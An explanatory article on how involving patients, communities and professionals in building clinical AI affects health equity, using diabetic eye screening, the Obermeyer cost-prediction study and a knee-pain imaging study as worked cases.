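# Stakeholder and community engagement in clinical AI and its effect on health equity

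## What clinical AI does, how it can treat groups unequally, and what engagement means

Clinical AI is software that learns from patient data and makes or helps make medical decisions. Hospitals and clinics use it to read scans and photographs, sort patients by urgency and predict who will fall ill. Small teams of engineers and doctors often build it, and their choices about what to predict, whose records to learn from and when to raise an alarm can leave some groups of patients worse served than others. Many researchers and public bodies think patients and communities should have a part in those choices. This is usually called engagement, a term that covers any involvement of people outside the development team, from hearing about a project to sharing in its decisions. Advocates hope engagement will improve health equity, meaning the absence of avoidable and unfair differences in health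 and care between groups.

Eye screening for people with diabetes shows how such a system works. Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. According to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, 589 million adults have diabetes and about 30% of them have retinopathy. Most of the world's roughly 233,000 ophthalmologists are in high-income countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries. Health services have turned to software partly because of that shortage.

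### A screening visit

IDx-DR, an eye-screening product, was the first system in any field of medicine that US regulators authorised to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician reading the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), funded by the product's maker, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices.

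Each visit in that trial began with an operator taking two pictures of each retina, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. The operator was a member of the practice's staff with four hours of training and no earlier experience of photographing eyes. An algorithm then checked focus, exposure and field of view. If the pictures failed, the operator could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with drops and make up to three more. The first set of four pictures passed for about 65% of participants, and 24% needed the drops.

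Once the pictures passed, a second algorithm searched them for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, which are signs of the disease. It combined the findings into a single score and compared it with a threshold that the developers had fixed before the trial began. A score above the threshold counted as positive. Each visit ended with one of three results: more than mild disease detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality.

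In ordinary use, a positive result leads to a referral. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" is meant narrowly here. No doctor checks the image on the spot, but the software only identifies people who should see a specialist, who then makes the final diagnosis. The specialist examines the patient and decides whether to treat, for instance with a laser or eye injections, or to monitor more closely. People with no disease or only mild disease come back in a year. The UK evaluations tried a more cautious arrangement, in which human graders check every image set the software flags and a sample of those it clears.

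### How to measure accuracy

A model's target is what its developers train it to predict. For IDx-DR, the target was more than mild retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. Researchers in the trial checked the system's output against a reference standard, the judgement they take as correct. For this standard, specialist photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote.

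A reference standard is a judgement and can be wrong. A scan that measures retinal thickness showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, but the readers, who worked from photographs, had found it in only 6 of them. A test that used only photographs as its standard could therefore count a missed case as a correct answer.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system classifies as positive, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system classifies as negative. Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The table applies those rates to 1,000 people with readable photographs. Of these, 122 have disease that warrants a referral, the same proportion as in England's national screening programme.

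| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System refers | 106 | 82 | 188 |
| System does not refer | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 122 | 878 | 1,000 |

The 16 are missed cases and the 82 are false referrals. False referrals make up 44% of all referrals, even though specificity is above 90%, because healthy people far outnumber sick people. Lowering the threshold would find some of the missed cases but produce more false referrals, and raising it would have the opposite effect.

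### Where inequality can enter

The best-known example of a wrong target is a commercial algorithm, from outside eye care, that chose patients in the United States for extra help with chronic illness. It used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need. Black Americans have more trouble reaching and affording care, so less is spent on their care for the same illness. In 2019 researchers found that the algorithm gave sicker Black patients the same risk level as white patients, according to *Digital health promotion*. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* (Bazzano, Mantsios and colleagues, 2025) reports that white patients were far more likely to get a place in the programme than equally sick Black patients. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. A disease grade reflects medical need much more closely than a bill does, but it also depends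 on human judgement. An article in Retina Today cites research in which expert graders were less confident in their readings of more pigmented retinas.

Missing data are another problem. Fewer than 20% of public retinal image datasets include patient demographics, and nearly half of the world's population is not represented in them, according to Retinal Physician. Developers who rely on these datasets may train a model on too few images from some groups, and without demographic labels they cannot check whether it performs worse for those groups.

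Using a single threshold for everyone can also produce different error rates in different groups. In eye screening, error rates seem to vary with age. In the IDx-DR trial, specificity was higher in people over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that a membrane in younger retinas reflects more light, which software can mistake for fatty deposits. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a 2026 evaluation of a different product in 1,051 patients, also found lower specificity in people under 65, and in those with type 1 diabetes. Because both products show the same age pattern, it is probably not specific to one of them. Younger patients without the disease are therefore more likely to spend a day on an unnecessary appointment.

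The software cannot grade some photographs. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, the system could not grade 20.9% of 4,537 patients' images for retinopathy, against 13.1% for human graders. Sensitivity and specificity usually exclude such patients, so it matters whether some groups are excluded more often than others. In the US trial, the accuracy figures excluded 73 of the 892 people who completed the visit, 33 because the software rejected their pictures and 40 because they lacked a completed grading from the reading centre. Nearly half of the 73 had a clouded lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but by their own counts Black participants were 34 of the 73 (46.6%) and 231 of the remaining 819 (28.2%), a gap that would be statistically significant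 in a simple comparison of two proportions.

The last weak point comes after the software produces a result, when patients referred for further care may be unable to attend because of distance, cost, lost wages or lack of insurance. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening at the point of care completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider in the usual way. Screening at the point of care removes one journey, but patients with a positive result still have to travel to a follow-up appointment.

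### Equal accuracy and equal health

A system can be equally accurate for every group without narrowing the gap in sight loss between them. Unusually strong evidence on accuracy comes from the north-east London screening programme, where researchers ran eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine screening visits. Retinal Physician reports that each system's results typically varied by less than 2% across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. The same review cites research showing that retinopathy advances at different rates in different ethnic groups. People whose disease advances faster can lose more sight between two equally accurate tests, and the comparison excludes people who never attend screening.

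In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 122 with the disease, and the system has 87.2% sensitivity in both. In the first group, 90% of people attend screening and 90% of those referred see the eye doctor, compared with 60% and 50% in the second. If illness doesn't affect who attends, about 86 people with the disease reach an eye doctor in the first group and 32 in the second. Equalizing the model's subgroup performance, meaning its accuracy measured separately for each group, would not narrow that difference, because the model is already equally accurate in both.

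Retina Today describes a measure that captures part of this, called "population-achieved sensitivity". It is the share of all cases in a population that a test finds, where the total includes cases among people the test never reaches. In the example, it is 78% for the first group and 52% for the second. A slightly less sensitive test that works for most people can score higher on this measure than a more sensitive test that works for few.

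Norz, Beeck and Ammenwerth (2026), in *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity*, reviewed 22 studies and found that they linked bias to patients' understanding, trust and involvement in their own care, in addition to accuracy and access. Hardly any of the studies had tested whether a remedy improved patients' understanding, trust or involvement.

### Degrees of engagement

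The literature has no standard definition of a community. *Principles of Community Engagement* (2025), a widely used handbook led by the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), instead lists common elements: people with social ties, shared perspectives and joint action. It adds that one person may belong to many communities and that power within each is often unequal. A community representative, who takes part on behalf of a group that the system will affect, may therefore speak for people who disagree with one another.

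Most scales of engagement derive from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) adapts it into five levels for decisions about data, and Harvard Catalyst's *Community Engagement Continuum flow chart* briefly defines the same five. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Level | What the organisers do | In an eye-screening project |
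|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tell people what they should know | A notice explains that software will read the photographs |
| Consult | Ask for views and consider them | Patients comment on a draft results letter |
| Involve | Work through the problem with people and build their concerns into the options | Patients explain why they miss appointments, and the team plans around the reasons |
| Collaborate | Bring people into the decision itself | Patients, doctors and engineers settle the threshold together |
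| Empower | Carry out what the public decides | A community board rules on whether the clinic uses the software |

Other bodies divide the scale differently. The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025), written with staff of the UK Ministry of Justice, has four levels and rates people's agency as low under both informing and consulting. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, also use four levels, and at the highest, stakeholders own both the process and its result. They classified 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. Participants had a say in the user interface in all 80, but they could influence the type of model, the features it used, its objective or its decision thresholds in only 8. They could not decide against using AI in any of them.

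Consultation, co-design and participatory design are different forms of engagement. In consultation, developers collect opinions and then make the decisions themselves. Delgado and colleagues describe co-design as creative work that stakeholders and designers do together throughout the design process, often on one particular product. Participatory design also has a political purpose, which is to give the people a system will affect a share in deciding what it does and how. It grew out of workplace labour organising. For example, patients who work with a designer throughout the design of a results screen are doing co-design. If they can also decide that the model should predict something else, the project becomes participatory design.

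Published work often ignores these distinctions. *Mapping definitions of co‐production and co‐design in health and social care* (Masterson, Areskoug Josefsson and colleagues, 2022) examined 979 articles and found that 352 did not define the term they used. The review excluded another 107 publications that used the terms without involving any patients, citizens or service users. Labelling a project "co-production" or "co-design" is therefore poor evidence of what its participants could decide.

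### Five claimed routes to less bias

Official guidance makes large claims for engagement. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders as a way to rebalance decision power, 22 as a way to anticipate risks and 16 as a way to build public understanding and trust. For bias in clinical AI, the argument runs along five routes:

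1. **A better target.** Patients steer developers towards the results that matter to them, which *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls patient-important outcomes.
2. **Better data.** People who have a say in how others use their data become more willing to take part, and the Ada Lovelace Institute expects more representative uses of data to follow.
3. **A threshold that reflects patients' values.** Those who will live with the errors help to decide how many false referrals are worth accepting to find one more case.
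4. **Earlier discovery of failures.** People who know a community's circumstances spot poor input variables, gaps and biases while developers can still fix them, as both Bazzano and colleagues and *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* argue.
5. **Greater trust and use.** People who helped to shape a system, or who know that others like them did, are more likely to accept the test and to act on its result.

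## Deciding who takes part and what they may decide

All five routes depend on who takes part and what they may decide. A panel of retired professionals may know little about losing a day's pay to attend a clinic, and a patient who only comments on a leaflet cannot change what a model predicts.

### What each party knows

Ophthalmologists know how retinopathy progresses, which stages need treatment and how a missed case can harm the patient. They can also see clinical limits that accuracy figures don't capture. For *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) convened 14 experts, including three ophthalmologists, to discuss a trial of eye-screening software in young people. The panel noted that a professional eye examination can check for several conditions at once, while the software may check for only one.

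Data scientists can tell other participants whether medical records contain the outcome someone wants to predict, whether there are enough images from a particular group, and how many false positives and false negatives a threshold would produce.

Social scientists know how to draw out the views of people who seldom speak in meetings and trace who bears the burdens of a new system. Nankya, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *Community engagement for artificial intelligence health research in Africa*, recommend including social scientists in AI teams to study effects on human rights and shared values.

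Community representatives know what it is like to use health care. Remfry, Reynolds and colleagues report in *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (2026) that people with several long-term conditions in this poor east London borough went to emergency departments because family doctors' appointments were so hard to get. A data scientist who didn't know this could attribute those visits to sudden illness rather than poor access to care.

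Each party also has its own interests. A quarter of the optometrists in one US survey worried that AI could replace them, and ophthalmologists in another worried about liability for its errors (Saad, Turgut and colleagues, *Stakeholder Attitudes on AI Integration in Ophthalmology*, 2025). Developers face pressure to publish and release products quickly (Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues, *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity*, 2025). Less is known about patients. Saad and colleagues found no comprehensive survey of their views on AI in eye care.

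Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues (2025), in *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health*, combine the five levels of engagement with five stages in the life of an AI system, from defining the problem to improving the model after release. They argue that a team can use any level at any stage, but they don't divide the decisions among professions. The table shows one possible division for an eye-screening project. In it, parties decide where they are responsible or will live with the consequences, and advise where they mainly supply facts.

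| Step | Ophthalmologists | Data scientists | Social scientists | Community representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting participants | Advise on who is most at risk of sight loss | Advise on which groups the data lack | Decide how to recruit | Decide which parts of the community need a seat |
| Choosing the target | Decide which stages of disease call for action | Advise on what the records contain | Advise on whom a target could disadvantage | Decide which outcomes matter most |
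| Collecting data | Advise on image quality and grading | Advise on how much data the model needs | Advise on how to ask for consent | Decide the terms on which people share data |
| Setting the threshold | Decide jointly with community representatives | Advise on the errors at each setting | Advise on who bears the cost of false referrals | Decide jointly with ophthalmologists |
| Testing | Decide on the reference standard | Decide on the method of analysis | Advise on which groups to compare | Decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable |
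| Use and oversight | Decide when safety requires a halt | Advise on changes in accuracy | Advise on complaints and unequal effects | Decide whether the benefits justify carrying on |

This gives community representatives far more say than participants had in most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed.

### Whom to recruit

AI-Multiply, a British project that applies AI to the records of people with several long-term conditions, recruited two groups in very different ways. Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025) evaluated the first in *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*. A team in Newcastle recruited 30 people from across the UK through networks that included a public involvement organisation and a health service trust. Most had already advised researchers. The team collected no formal demographic data, so it could not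 judge how well the group represented patients in general.

The project's second group took part in workshops in Tower Hamlets. Social Action for Health, a local charity, invited 22 people through its English classes, parenting groups and men's mental health groups. None had advised researchers before. Only three spoke English as their first language, six spoke no English, and 68% identified as Bengali. Remfry and colleagues contrast these participants with the "usual suspects" in this kind of work, who are mostly white, retired and middle class.

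The charity kept in touch by phone and WhatsApp and made sure that payment forms did not exclude anyone. An interpreter attended all six workshops. Participants drew where in their bodies they felt ill or well, made collages about their medicines and modelled in clay, so they did not need to read long documents or speak in front of a group. Nobody dropped out, but the project had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the art, the interpreter or the charity was the reason. One participant did say they would have left on the first day without the interpreter.

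Parker and colleagues advise against recruiting whoever is easiest to reach. They recommend looking for people of different genders, incomes and disability statuses within a racial group, because their experiences of racism differ. A team working on eye screening will also miss people who never attend if it recruits only in clinic waiting rooms.

Some developers don't know which community to approach. Nankya and colleagues, writing about African research in general, point out that developers often train models on data that others collected, and may never meet the people it describes. One dataset may combine clinic records, social media posts and genetic research, each with its own guidelines on engagement. Recruiting online would miss many people, since only 43% of Africans had internet access in 2021. Data collection also tends to leave out informal workers, and 92% of women's employment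 in sub-Saharan Africa is informal.

### Whether professionals can stand in for patients

Asking a nurse or a charity manager what patients want is quicker than finding the patients. Parker and colleagues report that Delgado and colleagues saw this reliance on stand-ins in their interviews with AI designers. The stand-ins often know a great deal, but they are not the people whose data train the model or whose care depends on it.

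The expert panel on eye-screening trials had a similar weakness. It had two patient advocates but no category of panellist for young people with diabetes, who were involved in the trial it discussed. Nichol and colleagues looked for all their panellists by searching the medical literature, which favours people who publish. The panel agreed that patients need clearer ways to contribute to the evaluation of clinical AI.

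In Ontario, Abejirinde and colleagues invited patients and professionals to the same workshop. Their team plans to use two models to predict type 2 diabetes and its complications in a region where the disease is common. The 30 people who attended in May 2024 included 6 patients or caregivers, 2 representatives of community organisations, 12 members of the project team and 3 people from its funder. The rest were health care providers and public health leaders. Participants said that projects should involve both patients themselves and the organisations that represent them.

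The mix of people at the workshop matters because they voted on which principles should guide engagement. There were 23 voters, but only 15 of those present came from outside the project team and the funder, so at least 8 voters belonged to those two groups. Trust came first, followed by equity, accountability, transparency, co-design and value alignment. Power-sharing and empowerment, which were also on the original list, did not reach the top six. Abejirinde and colleagues do not report how the patients voted, so readers cannot tell whether patients alone would have chosen differently.

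Professionals can add to what patients say, but a team that hears only from professionals cannot find out what those professionals have missed.

### Payment and training

Participants in Tower Hamlets received supermarket vouchers for each workshop. In Ontario, patients, caregivers and community representatives received a gift card worth 150 Canadian dollars, plus parking and travel costs. Nichol and colleagues did not pay their experts, and 10 of the 24 people they invited declined for lack of time or did not reply. Professionals can often count such work as part of their job, while a patient may have to give up wages to attend. None of these projects tested how payment affected who took part.

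Training matters because people can't easily argue about a system they don't understand. AI-Multiply began with introductory workshops on AI and data science. Contributors welcomed the workshops, but their confidence still varied. One who felt less informed than the others wrote that they "may have held back a bit in contributing".

In Tower Hamlets, participants tried DALL-E 2, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Many of its pictures showed white people in Western artistic styles, and when a participant asked for the style of Shahabuddin, a well-known Bangladeshi artist, the result did not resemble his work. This surprised participants who had thought AI was highly accurate. The exercise made bias easy to see, although a picture generator is very different from a model that predicts illness. Some people were uncomfortable using a laptop, and Remfry and colleagues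 suggest offline activities in future.

Researchers need training too. Many of AI-Multiply's junior researchers had little experience of working with patients, so the project set up informal one-hour sessions every two weeks where the researchers presented their ideas to contributors. One researcher said the group had "challenged" them to consider other ways of implementing their machine learning tools.

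The project also brought contributors into its data engineering meetings, where researchers made many of the technical choices. Some researchers feared that this would disrupt the discussion, so the involvement lead picked two experienced contributors, one who knew about AI and one who knew about data, to take turns attending. The arrangement lasted, and both were later invited to comment on papers and help shape grant applications. But it gave access to the contributors who were already most like the researchers. People such as those in the Tower Hamlets group would need much more support to take part in these meetings.

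### When to involve people

The Ontario team built both models before its workshop. Patients had no part in choosing the problem or developing the models, as Abejirinde and colleagues acknowledge, so they could influence only how the region would use them. The team plans to set up a community advisory group for the next stages.

AI-Multiply involved people earlier, but others had already made some of the important decisions. The funding call fixed the topic, and researchers had to apply for health records before the work began, which can take years. When participants in Tower Hamlets later identified local pharmacies as important to their care, the project had no pharmacy data to study. Nankya and colleagues describe a related problem in Africa, where funders and institutions in richer countries often set the research agenda before local communities have any say.

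One junior researcher in AI-Multiply had the opposite worry, that the project sometimes involved people before the researchers knew what they were doing. That concern is fair for technical details, but input on which data to use has a practical deadline. It should come before the researchers apply for records, because any idea that needs other data will probably have to wait for another project.

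### When the parties disagree

In AI-Multiply, contributors suggested predicting quality of life, independence and periods of wellness, while researchers favoured outcomes such as hospital readmission and death. In practice, the choice depended on what the records contained, and they held little data on what contributors had asked for.

The team responded with a traffic-light system that showed which ideas were feasible. This made the limits clearer but did not give contributors more power to change them. One contributor asked the team to explain which suggestions it had rejected and why. Such explanations would also let contributors question whether a limit is fixed. For example, housing quality mattered a great deal to the Tower Hamlets group but is rarely in health records. Remfry and colleagues suggest that future projects could link those records to housing data.

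Other projects used formal procedures. In Ontario, participants wrote their ideas in silence before discussing them, which makes it harder for senior professionals to dominate. Nichol and colleagues ran anonymous surveys and counted a statement as a consensus if at least 80% of respondents agreed. They took the statements that split the panel to a final meeting. Ten people answered the second survey, so a statement could have passed with eight votes even if both patient advocates had opposed it.

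These methods help people to speak, but a majority vote still favours the group with the most seats. For decisions that affect patients most, such as setting the threshold, a project could require the agreement of community representatives and name in advance who will settle a deadlock.

### Tokenism and extraction

Critics argue that engagement often appears to share power without actually doing so. One form of this is tokenism, a word that Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, use for involving people mainly to satisfy a requirement, or for treating one person as the representative of a large and varied group. Another is extraction, in which a project takes people's time, stories or data and gives little back. Sloane and colleagues, among others, have warned of this in machine learning.

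According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022, quoted in Parker and colleagues), projects that involve people only in low-level design leave "little room (if at all any)" to negotiate larger objectives. In eye screening, for example, patients might help label images and word the results letter without anyone asking them whether the money would be better spent on transport to existing clinics.

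Parker and colleagues, all of Google, looked for these problems in research on health AI. They searched a large library of computing papers and based their review on 25, including 11 that did not meet their criteria but gave useful context. They identify eight gaps and suggest a remedy for each.

| Gap | What past projects mostly lacked | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream design | Attention to social causes of poor health, such as racism | Raise these causes with participants directly |
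| Community-level approaches | Work with communities as well as individuals | Involve communities in everything from datasets to policy |
| Prior knowledge | A record of what participants knew or learned about AI and health | Let researchers and participants teach one another |
| Power | Discussion of who controls health AI | Examine who makes decisions and how communities have changed them |
| Flourishing | Aims beyond preventing and managing disease | Ask what would help people to live well |
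| Emotion | Interest in how people feel about their circumstances and care | Ask where AI should and should not deal with emotions |
| Relationalism | Attention to how relationships affect health | Hold group workshops and design for social support |
| Longitudinal design | More than one session with participants | Set up standing panels, for instance with churches |

Some of these gaps matter less for a system with a narrow use. Software that grades retinal photographs can do little for a person's sense of purpose, but gaps in knowledge, power and time affect any project that asks patients to help make decisions. The remedies are also untested, and Parker and colleagues call for trials of them with the communities concerned. They know of no instrument that measures how much AI design work supports health equity.

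Supporters of engagement reply that much tokenism comes from poor practice that teams can correct. Most of the complaints Thompson and colleagues collected were about familiar problems, such as rushed sessions, jargon and a lack of feedback, which the UK's standards for public involvement already address. Thompson and colleagues' evidence is limited, since some of their surveys had as few as eight respondents and they had not yet interviewed the researchers.

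Engagement can also benefit the people who take part. People in Tower Hamlets made friends, learned about AI and showed their art at a local exhibition that drew more than 80 visitors. Remfry and colleagues regard taking part as a democratic right that is valuable whether or not it improves the research. They also cite a project on severe mental illness that shifted towards AI systems whose results can be explained after patients became involved.

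Researchers who limit engagement can at least report those limits openly. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports a randomised trial with surgical patients in which three patient advisers reviewed the trial's materials. The paper describes their role as consultative and states that public contributors had no authority over the trial's design, outcomes or analysis.

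These replies answer the charge of tokenism better than they answer Birhane and colleagues' criticism. A well-run workshop with fair payment and good feedback can still leave every important decision with the developers. Parker and colleagues argue that a community should be able to reject AI at any point. Neither AI-Multiply nor the Ontario project reports giving participants that power.

### Chatbots in place of patients

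In 2026 the difficulty of recruiting patients led to a dispute over whether AI could simulate them. In *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research*, Steele, Strachan and colleagues (2026) presented Panelyze, a system that creates fictional patients and has them discuss a research proposal.

A language model first writes the characters, and the software checks that the mix of ages, ethnic groups and occupations stays within 10% of census figures. Researchers can edit each character, for example to add a disability. The system then extracts the main points of the proposal and generates a half-hour discussion, led by a fictional facilitator. It uses the transcript to produce plain-English summaries and a score out of 100, based on the UK's standards for public involvement.

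Steele and colleagues tested it on the proposal for a ten-year heart trial. The fictional patients objected that clinic visits would cost working people their wages and that YouTube videos would not reach people without internet access. The proposal scored 79 and lost marks for having no patient advisory group.

Steele and colleagues present the system as a supplement to human panels, which have their own bias towards people who are free during the day. A researcher can at least see and adjust the make-up of a simulated panel. The team says that in early comparisons the simulated and human panels agreed on key issues and each raised points the other had missed, but it has not published the data.

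Lammons and colleagues, three professionals who work in patient involvement and a member of the public, argue that such a system cannot supply lived experience. A chatbot produces text from patterns in its training data, which may misrepresent the groups missing from human panels. They fear that researchers short of time and money will let the simulation replace real people, even if those researchers intend it only as a first step. Researchers would also lose what they learn from talking to patients. They add that the paper on Panelyze describes no clear role for public contributors in designing or governing the tool.

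The published test does little to settle the question. Matching a panel to the census makes its demographics realistic, but not necessarily its opinions. The score isn't an independent check, because a second language model calculates it from the simulated conversation. An experienced trial manager could probably have predicted the objection about lost wages. A better test would give the same proposals to a simulated panel and a human one, then count how many of the human panel's unexpected points the simulated panel also raised.

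Better models might do well on that test, which would make simulation useful for finding obvious problems before a meeting. They still could not fill the role that the table of roles gives to community representatives. A simulated patient has no data to withhold and will never be wrongly referred, so its agreement to a threshold carries no authority.

Lammons and colleagues accept AI for translation, captions and other help that lets more people take part, provided that everyone present consents. For any other use, their checklist starts with whether a person could answer the question from experience. If so, researchers should ask at least one such person.

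## Choosing the clinical task and what the model predicts

Before training a model, a team has to turn a broad aim, such as helping the sickest patients, into a quantity that a computer can learn to predict from existing records. Data scientists call this step problem formulation. It sets both the clinical task (what the software is for) and the target (what the model predicts). Participants in the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed seldom had a say in this step.

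### How cost came to stand in for illness

The best evidence on what a poor target does comes from the American algorithm that used predicted cost to choose patients for extra help with chronic illness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had something outsiders rarely get from a commercial product: its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, all of them insured. The inequality entered through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable:

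1. Health systems wanted to offer extra nursing and appointments to the patients who would benefit most, which is very hard to measure.
2. They assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.
3. The developers measured need by cost. Insurers already hold everyone's bills, and Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is an efficient measure that needs no data cleaning.
4. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total cost in the next. The developers left race out of the inputs.
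5. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3% of scores for the programme. It asked family doctors to consider everyone else above the 55th percentile.

Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and child care problems that can keep insured people from using care, and treatment by doctors that may discourage some Black patients from returning. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore, on average, rank Black patients below equally sick white patients, even if it has no information about race.

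A routine accuracy check would have missed this because the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The gap appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with the number of active chronic conditions. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Diabetes and blood pressure were also worse among the Black patients.

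### What a different target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
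| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. But the new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters to a programme that partly aims to save money.

A larger figure from the same paper, which gets more attention, comes from a simulation in which correcting the bias raised the percentage of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is easy to misread as the percentage of Black patients who were selected. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. These swaps relied on data about how ill people turned out to be, which no model has in advance, so the rise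 from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target can achieve in practice.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised their share to 26.9%.

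The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but had the model predict an index of predicted health and predicted cost instead of future cost alone. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They began an unpaid collaboration, aiming to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

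The new target also has a weakness, because a chronic condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. People who have trouble seeing a doctor may therefore look healthier than they are, and if so, even the corrected model would underestimate their need.

### Predicting pain instead of a radiologist's grade

A severity grade is closer to medical need than a bill is, but it can also miss part of an illness. In the United States, Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee, a joint disease, report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress or isolation, or from knee damage that the standard Kellgren–Lawrence grade doesn't capture. That grade runs from 0 to 4, and its developers worked with white British patients decades ago.

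The answer affects treatment, because surgery can help only with problems inside the knee. Pierson and colleagues (2021) looked for such problems in the X-rays of 4,172 people in the United States who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Each person had completed a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. The team trained a neural network on 2,877 of these people to predict the pain score from the X-ray, then tested it on the other 1,295. Pain was the main target, but the team also trained the network to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the standard grade.

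In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the grade did.

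| Pain gap | Size in points | Radiologists' grade accounts for | Network's score accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below $50,000 and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| No college degree and degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

More than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained, and some of it may well come from causes outside the knee. The network also predicted individual people's pain poorly. Its score explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

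The network's score still predicted pain after the team adjusted for race, income and education, and it predicted pain better than the standard grade within each group. This is evidence against the concern that the network had simply learned to recognise Black patients from their X-rays and predicted more pain for them. In tests at clinics whose data was not used in training, the score accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the standard grade.

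The team also retrained the network without any Black patients and, for comparison, on five mixed groups of the same size, made by removing other patients at random. The version trained without Black patients narrowed the racial pain gap 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did, and the mixed versions narrowed it 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. Training the network to predict pain therefore helped even without Black patients in the training data, but it helped about twice as much with diverse data, so how teams collect data also matters.

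Pierson and colleagues simulated who might qualify for knee surgery under two rules. The first required severe pain and a radiologist's grade of 3 or higher. The second replaced the grade with the network's score and set the cut-off so that the same number of knees counted as severely diseased. Under the second rule, the proportion of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the proportion that were severely painful but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

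Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative. They did not observe how surgeons decide whether to operate. Formal guidelines require only some visible damage, although in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to have surgery. They could not tell which features of the knee the network relied on. They also did not test whether the newly eligible patients would do well after surgery, and a knee replacement is a serious operation to offer based on an unexplained score.

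### What the corrected targets prove

Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that the target matters, because the three models differed only in their target. The knee study replaced the radiologist with a machine and also replaced the grade with pain, so either change could explain the gain. But when the team trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade, it reproduced the grade closely, which suggests that the gain came mostly from the target.

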